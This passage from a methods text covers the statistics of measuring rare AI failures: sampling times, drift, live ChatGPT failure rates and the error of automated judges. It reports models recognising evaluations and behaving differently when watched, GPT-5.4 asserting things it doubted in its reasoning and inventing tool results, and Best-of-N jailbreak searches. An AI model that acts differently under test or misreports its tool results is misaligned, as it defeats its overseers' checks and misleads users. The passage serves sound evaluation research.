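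A large test also gives a tighter bound on the model's failure rate on a single day. With no failures, 3,000 trials give a 95% upper bound of 0.1% for that day, whereas 100 trials give 3%. The evaluator can combine 30 daily samples of 100 trials to bound the month's average rate, but only if the model stays the same. If the developer updates it every two weeks, the daily samples never reach 3,000 trials on one version.

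Running the large test after each change therefore makes more sense than running it on set dates. Outside evaluators may not know when a model has changed, but they can check cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that records the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its answer and tests whether they differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain. It can detect a change as small as a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of other methods. The method found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of API endpoints. It doesn't show whether a shift made the model more harmful, so an evaluator would still have to run the large test.

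### Drift and bursts

Even an unchanged model can start to fail more often if its users' requests change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) defines this drift as a measurable difference between the prompts real users send after deployment and the prompts used to fine-tune the model.

Williams and colleagues compared weekly misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. For the categories that varied most, it changed more between models. OpenAI also updated the model's standing instructions during these periods, so changes in use are not the only possible cause. Some of the variation is probably chance. The sample for GPT-5.2 averaged about 27,000 conversations a week, which at the measured rate would include only one or two cases of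 unsafe advice about self-harm.

The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. Drift was still fairly small over these months. If the simulation had matched the live system perfectly, drift would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category.

Some faults come and go. Suppose a fault is active in one hour out of ten, at random, and makes 10% of conversations fail while it lasts. The average failure rate is 1%. A test that runs within a single hour misses the fault 90% of the time, whether it contains 3,000 trials or 3 million, because trials in the same hour form a cluster in which either all are exposed to the fault or none are. Spreading 3,000 trials over a month would produce about 30 failures.

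### Choosing the sampling times

Sampling at regular intervals can mislead if the failure rate also varies on a regular cycle. Suppose 2% of conversations fail at night and none fail during the day. Daily samples taken at noon will always show 0%, and those taken at midnight will show about 2%. Sampling every 25 hours instead moves each sample an hour later in the day, so the measured rate rises and falls over 25 days, although the real cycle lasts one day. Engineers call this false slow cycle an alias.

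Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the average scores to daily and weekly cycles, and suggest that providers may use methods that need less computation when their servers are busy.

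The evidence for these cycles is weak. The analysis tested 87 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of looking significant when there was no rhythm, so about four would look significant by chance, and six did. Random differences between answers would alone give averages of ten answers a variance of about 0.0068. The paper's figures imply a total variance of about 0.0069, so any cycle could explain very little of it. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or time of day.

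The pattern could still come from the users, since they ask different things at night and at weekends. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend sampling at even intervals over one or more whole weeks, at least daily and ideally every hour. Daily samples should not all fall at the same hour, or they will miss any daily cycle.

There are three common ways to choose the times. The table shows the chance that a day's sample includes a failure, assuming 12 conversations a day, constant traffic, and a fault that makes every conversation fail while it is active.

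| Sampling times | Fault active for one two-hour period | Fault active for the first five minutes of every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65% | 65% |
| Every two hours, from a random start (systematic) | 100% | 8% |
| One random time in each two-hour slot (stratified) | 75% to 100% | 65% |

Systematic sampling works best when failures come in a single burst and worst when they recur on the same cycle as the sampling. Stratified timing is the safest choice when the evaluator doesn't know the pattern of failures. Traffic varies, so the evaluator has to weight each hour by its share of conversations.

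### Failure rates in live ChatGPT traffic

Williams and colleagues published failure rates from samples of real ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's reasoning models. Besides the exclusions described earlier, they left out employees, API traffic, the coding product Codex and anyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. An automated judge labelled only the last response in each sampled conversation. The table gives failures per 100,000 responses.

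| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling period | Aug–Nov 2025 | Nov–Dec 2025 | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | 12–26 March 2026 |
| Conversations, roughly | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
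| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Dishonesty was more common. In 322 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 presented information as true despite indicating otherwise in its reasoning, and in 207 it misstated or invented tool results.

The sample sizes are approximate and are given in conversations, while the rates are per response. For extremism under GPT-5, a single case in 200,000 responses would give a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, so the published rate of 0.1 must have a different denominator. If each conversation contributed one response, the self-harm rates come from about 10 cases for GPT-5.2 and 26 for GPT-5.4. The 95% intervals would then be roughly 2.4 to 9.2 and 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

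The researchers also searched the GPT-5.4 sample for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They assumed that their automated search would recognise a new kind if it appeared at least ten times. Under that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, the 700,000 responses rule out any new kind with a rate above about 1 in 35,000. A failure at that rate would almost certainly appear at least once in the sample, but one example may not be enough for anyone to recognise a pattern.

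### Why larger tests don't close the gap with real use

A test on a set date usually relies on prompts that someone wrote for it. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, measuring similarity once by shared words and once by meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by meaning, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the real queries.

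This is partly to be expected, because prompts about one subject resemble each other more than they resemble queries about everything. The real queries also come from ordinary use, and Kaur points out that the benchmarks could be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks. Kaur also describes the two benchmarks as partly redundant, but by the paper's measures of distance between whole collections, they are about as far from each other as from the real queries.

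Running more trials doesn't change a test's mix of prompts. If a benchmark omits the 20 faulty situations in the running example, it will produce no failures in 3,000 trials or in 3 million. Using test results to bound the failure rate in real use requires an assumption about how the two differ, for example that no situation is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test. Under that assumption, the real failure rate is at most ten times the test's rate, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 from the test becomes 1 in 100 for real use.

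Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI states on its alignment research blog that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated, and searched that reasoning for any thoughts about oversight.

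| Measure | Live conversations | Simulated deployment | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning states that it is being evaluated | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The first measure shows what the model can recognise when someone asks, which may be more than it recognises unprompted. The second can miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. It also depends heavily on the test scenario. Nearly all of the 26.8% comes from one scenario, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples, and the figure was zero in several others.

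The simulations came much closer to live use. However, the choice of model that wrote the transcript can distort such comparisons. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that models acting as judges rated transcripts written by Claude differently from those by GPT and Gemini, even after the judge had rewritten up to the last nine messages. The paper recommends using transcripts from the judge's own model family. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 both to write the responses and to classify them, so this problem probably affects their comparison less.

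A model's failure rate can be much lower in tests than in real use if it recognises most test prompts. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 responses when it classifies a prompt as a test and once in 100 otherwise. If it classifies 99% of test prompts and 5% of real ones as tests, it will fail about once in 5,000 responses in the test and once in 105 in real use. A test of 3,000 prompts would have a 55% chance of showing no failures. A test of 3 million would measure the 1 in 5,000 rate to within about 8%, but the rate in real use would still be 48 times higher.

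### What live sampling misses

Live samples avoid most of these problems, but privacy rules limit who can examine them. During the 2025 fault, Anthropic's privacy controls protected users but slowed the diagnosis, because they restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported as feedback.

Users can also stay out of the sample. Someone planning to misuse ChatGPT could use a temporary chat or refuse to share data, and Williams and colleagues would not have seen the conversation. Because the excluded conversations are never checked, their failure rate could be as high as 100%. If they make up 5% of all use, the upper bound on the overall failure rate can't fall below 5%, even if the other 95% contains no failures.

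Outside evaluators usually have no access to live conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested public WildChat conversations as a substitute, using five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of failure. For 95% of the comparisons, the predicted rate was within a factor of 11 of the live rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to work by agents, which is scarce in WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

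Finally, a live sample can find a failure only after the model has produced it for a real user. In the case at the start of this section, even if a reviewer had caught the fault at the end of day 10, it would already have affected about 10,000 conversations. Developers can reduce that number by releasing a new version to a small group first, as Anthropic does. If 1% of users had received the faulty version, it would have failed in about 100 conversations on the first day. To keep the same 63% chance of finding the fault, the evaluator would have to draw all 100 daily conversations from that group, because a sample from the whole service would include only about one conversation from it.

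## Errors by the judge that labels failures

The running example has so far assumed a judge that never makes mistakes. Most large tests use a language model as the judge, and it makes two kinds of error. It misses some failures, and it raises false alarms on some harmless outputs. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags. (Many papers give the specificity instead, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.)

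### How false alarms swamp a rare rate

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and flags 1% of harmless outputs. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a set of 100,000 random responses contains 100 failures and 99,900 harmless outputs. The judge flags 90 of the failures and 999 of the harmless outputs, so the raw failure rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate. Only about 8% of the flagged outputs are failures.

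This judge labels 99% of responses correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. The raw rate also depends little on how often the model fails. Doubling the true failure rate would raise the raw rate only from 1.09% to 1.18%, and a model that never failed would still have a raw rate of 1%.

The same judge works well when failures are common. If the model failed on 20% of responses, the raw rate would be 18.8% and 96% of the flags would be right. The two kinds of error can also offset each other. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge made 8 errors that raised the measured rate and 16 that lowered it, so the 24 errors together lowered the rate by only 4 percentage points. That can't happen in the running example, because false alarms add a full percentage point and missed failures can subtract at most a tenth of a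 point.

### Measured errors on harmful outputs

Recent comparisons of automated judges with human labels found false-alarm rates well above 1%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. *SARSteer* (2025) checked a judge of responses from models that take audio input, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three automated evaluators. Some of the rates below for the six jailbreak judges are derived from the published accuracy, precision and F1 scores.

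| Source | Judge | Human-labelled outputs | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | One language model | 500 | 14% | 1.6% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Three evaluators combined | 600 | At most 4.6% for any tested model | 11% (cyber) to 33% (biology) |
| Mu | JADES | 330 | 3.9% | 8% |
| Mu | JailbreakBench | 330 | 12% | 25% |

JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best in Mu's comparison. About 22% of the 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, and 87% of the responses JADES flagged were among them. If only 1 in 1,000 responses were successful jailbreaks and JADES had the same error rates, about 2% of its flags would be correct. The share would probably be higher in practice, because the 330 responses exclude refusals, which are easy to recognise as harmless.

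The direction of the errors also varies. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge configurations on conversations with AI companions, and their false-alarm rates on harmless conversations ranged from 3% to 90%. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, a judge called Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when its prompt contained no examples. One judge's safety filter blocked it from judging some outputs, disproportionately the misaligned ones. An evaluator who dropped such cases would lose failures the test was meant to find.

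How researchers choose outputs for validation can also distort the estimated error rates. For two of its models, *AI Security Leaderboard* balanced the sample between outputs its evaluators had flagged and outputs they had not. If an evaluator did this with the judge in the running example, using 500 outputs of each kind, the unweighted results would show a false-alarm rate of 48% instead of the true 1%, and a miss rate of about 0.1% instead of the true 10%. Weighting each group by its share of the population corrects this on average, but 500 unflagged outputs would usually contain no misses.

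### Correcting for known error rates

A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes the bias if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for language-model judges. Let p be the true failure rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and q the raw rate. Flags come from the failures the judge catches and the harmless outputs it wrongly flags, so

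q = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

In the running example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or exactly 0.001.

Because q and f are almost equal, a small error in f causes a large error in the corrected failure rate. Suppose people have confirmed 1,000 outputs as harmless, and the evaluator estimates f as the share of them that the judge flags. The corrected failure rate is 0.32% if the judge flags 8 outputs, 0.10% if it flags 10, and −0.13% if it flags 12. Even if the evaluator knew q and s exactly, the corrected rate would be negative about 42% of the time.

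Choi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance. With M automated labels, and with n₁ confirmed failures and n₀ confirmed harmless outputs for measuring the judge, it is

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/M + p² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n₀]/(s − f)²

With 100,000 automated labels, 100 confirmed failures and 1,000 confirmed harmless outputs, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points, more than three times the true rate. Uncertainty about the judge's false-alarm rate accounts for 99% of the variance, so extra automated labels would hardly help. Lowering the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 110,000 confirmed harmless outputs, or about 50,000 if automated labels were unlimited. If people instead labelled random responses and the evaluator ignored the judge, about 4,000 labels would achieve the same standard error.

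Even when errors are common, the correction can fail to reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues compared it with direct human checking for 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, with one model in each pair judging the other's answers. The correction required fewer human labels in only 6 pairs, even though the comparison assumed that automated labels were free and unlimited. In one pair, correcting a judge that was right 84% of the time took four times as many human labels as direct checking.

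Uncertainty about sensitivity matters less here. If s were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the corrected rate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%. But sensitivity is hard to measure because measuring it requires real failures. In Anglin's example, a classifier finds 88% of 30 known cases, and the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 72% to 96%. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, people would have to check about 30,000 random responses to find 30 failures.

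Impossible results also occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because the judge's specificity for that catalogue was estimated from three labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect people found. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing while people confirmed 23 defects, so the formula gave a rate of zero or less.

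*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero, so a published zero means only that the raw rate was no higher than the estimated false-alarm rate. The paper calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling both the data and the judge's error rates, so the intervals include uncertainty about the judge. If the judge had made no false alarms during validation, the intervals would omit uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, because every resample would set that rate to zero.

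Reusing one judge's error rates for several models is also risky, because the rates can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured Youden's J, which is s − f, for judges of answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction that assumed equal error rates for two models could make the wrong one look better with high confidence. Much smaller differences matter when failures are rare. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 1% for an old model and 1.1% for a new one, using the old rate for the new model would make a true failure rate of 0.10% look like 0.21%.

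### Checking the flags and a sample of the rest

A better approach is to use the judge to decide which outputs people should check. An automated judge labels every response, then people check all the flagged outputs and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The two groups are strata, so

estimated failure rate = (share flagged) × (share of flags confirmed) + (share unflagged) × (failure rate in the unflagged sample)

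Suppose the evaluator can now collect 100,000 responses and label them all automatically, but human labels are scarce. People check all 1,089 flagged outputs and 3,000 of the 98,911 unflagged ones. They confirm 90 failures among the flagged outputs. The full set of unflagged outputs contains another 10.

The standard error is 0.020 percentage points, compared with 0.049 if people had checked the same number of random responses. About four-fifths of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged sample, which has a 74% chance of containing none of the 10 missed failures. If it contains none, the estimate is 0.09%. If it contains one, that failure counts as 33 in the whole set, and the estimate rises to 0.12%.

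The unflagged sample matters even more for an upper bound. If that sample contains no failures, the 95% bound on the overall rate is about 0.23%, and more than half of that comes from failures the judge may have missed. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to check about 30,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures to show that the failure rate among unflagged outputs is below 1 in 10,000.

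In this example, about 1 in 9,900 unflagged outputs is a missed failure, so 30,000 checks would find at least one 95% of the time. If the judge caught 99% of failures, the rate would fall to about 1 in 99,000, and 30,000 checks would find none 74% of the time. People would still have to do all 30,000 checks, because a better judge makes it more likely that they find no failures but doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to show that missed failures are rare.

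Human mistakes also matter at this scale. A person who wrongly marks one harmless output in 10,000 as a failure would make about three such mistakes in 30,000 checks. Some outputs are also ambiguous. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses and settled their disagreements, but 108 responses still had no clear "safe" or "harmful" label. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automated judges disagreed, so the share would be lower in ordinary traffic. The evaluator should decide beforehand how to count borderline cases and have a second person check every failure found in the unflagged sample.

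Some studies collect human labels only for flagged outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected more than 6,000 labels for outputs that one automated judge had flagged, and left out the rest because most were harmless. Such labels show what share of the flags is correct, but not how many failures the judge missed. In the running example, multiplying the raw rate by that share would give 0.09%, which leaves out a tenth of the failures.

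### Combining many automated labels with few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's two error rates. People label a random sample of responses, and the judge labels both this sample and a much larger set. The evaluator then calculates

estimated failure rate = (judge's rate in the large set) − (judge's rate in the human-labelled sample − human rate in that sample)

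The part in brackets measures the judge's average error, so subtracting it removes the bias whatever kind of mistakes the judge makes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. When failures are rare, PPI can still be much worse than ignoring the judge. In the running example, the human-labelled sample contains about ten false alarms for every failure, and random variation in their number adds noise directly to the estimate.

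A tuned version multiplies the judge's labels by a weight λ. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a suitable λ guarantees that the estimate's variance is no higher than it would be with human labels alone. In the running example, the best λ is about 0.08, close to the share of the judge's flags that are correct.

The table shows the variance of each method as a multiple of the variance from human labels alone. The figures are for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a sensitivity of 90% and unlimited automated labels.

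| False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 12.6 | 10.0 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 1.35 | 1.10 | 0.57 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

When failures are rare, tuned PPI reduces the variance by roughly the sensitivity times the share of flags that are correct. The reduction is only 7% in the first row but 81% in the last. A judge that caught half the failures, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, would reduce the variance by 42%. Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J before trusting a corrected estimate, but J would rank this judge (0.50) below the one in the first row (0.89), which reduces the variance far less.

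*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed, which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the judge's labels carry no information. Using the judge in the running example would reduce the number of human labels needed for a standard error of 0.05 points only slightly, from 4,000 to about 3,700.

These figures also depend on the evaluator knowing the best λ. In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the human labels, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the estimated λ and the estimated failure rate are both zero.

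Choosing which outputs people label helps more. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* allows strata based on the automated labels. In the running example, Neyman allocation would send about 23% of the human labels to the flagged 1% of outputs and 77% to the rest, which is close to the split in the two-stage check above.

### Repeated ratings and panels of judges

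A judge that mislabels an output once tends to mislabel it again, so having it rate each output several times removes fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, requiring at least six flags in ten ratings would reduce a false-alarm rate of 1% to about 2 in 10 billion. But in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, described earlier, ten ratings carried less information than two independent ones on the main test set.

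The study used seven open models, which judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Taking more ratings would add almost nothing. For one model, by the paper's calculation, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. The errors of harm judges may be less correlated. But at a correlation of 0.7, which is within the measured range, a majority vote of ten ratings would lower the false-alarm rate only from 1% to about 0.9% under a beta-binomial model.

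Agreement between repeated ratings can also make a judge seem more accurate than it is. In the study, a standard statistical model inferred the judges' error rates from repeated ratings, without human labels. Because it treated the ratings as independent, it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set.

Adding a second judge helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. In one experiment, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) counted an error only when two judges with different prompts both reported it. Under that rule, two independent judges like the one in the running example would have a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and a sensitivity of 81%. If the second judge repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be 0.3%, and only about a fifth of the failures they both reported would be real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests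 on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but human labellers consistently disagreed with them.

### When targeted sampling finds the judge's mistakes

Sampling where failures are likely can also increase false alarms, because the judge may mistake a harmless answer to a dangerous request for a harmful one. *SARSteer* found that its judge flagged some safe responses because of their topic.

Suppose the evaluator takes 1,500 responses from the 100 suspected situations in the running example. About 150 are failures, and the judge catches 135. If the judge also flags 20% of harmless responses on these topics, it adds 270 false alarms. Weighting by the stratum's 1% share corrects for the extra sampling but not for the wrong labels, so the suspected situations appear to contribute 0.27% to the overall failure rate instead of 0.1%.

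False alarms outside the suspected group are fewer, but each has a larger weight. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 1,500 responses from the remaining situations would produce about 15 false alarms, adding 0.99 percentage points to the estimate. People should therefore check flags from both groups, and an evaluator who uses the Rogan–Gladen correction needs separate error rates for each group.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. It samples views of content on an online platform, favouring risky and widely seen items, and weights the results. A language model labels the sample, and the operators test the model on a separate set with trusted labels. The platform keeps the absolute violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with the model's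 false-alarm rate.

Adaptive searches can make the problem worse because they use the judge's labels to choose what to sample next. In the running example, a first round of 3,000 random draws would produce about 30 false alarms and 3 correct flags. A method that then sampled more prompts like the flagged ones would mostly find harmless outputs that the judge mislabels. Kim and colleagues avoided this by testing arithmetic, where the correct answers are known.

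Searches that try many variations of one request have a similar weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* studied an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. If a model never fails and the judge's false-alarm rate is 1%, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

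The paper also concludes that judges perform little better than chance, but the researchers tested them on an unusually hard set of outputs. One judge had already flagged every output, and the set was balanced between harmful and harmless cases. The result shows how poorly other judges sort the outputs that a search finds, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for ordinary responses. To make searches more reliable, the researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. This makes it more likely that at least one is a real failure, though a person still has to check which ones are.
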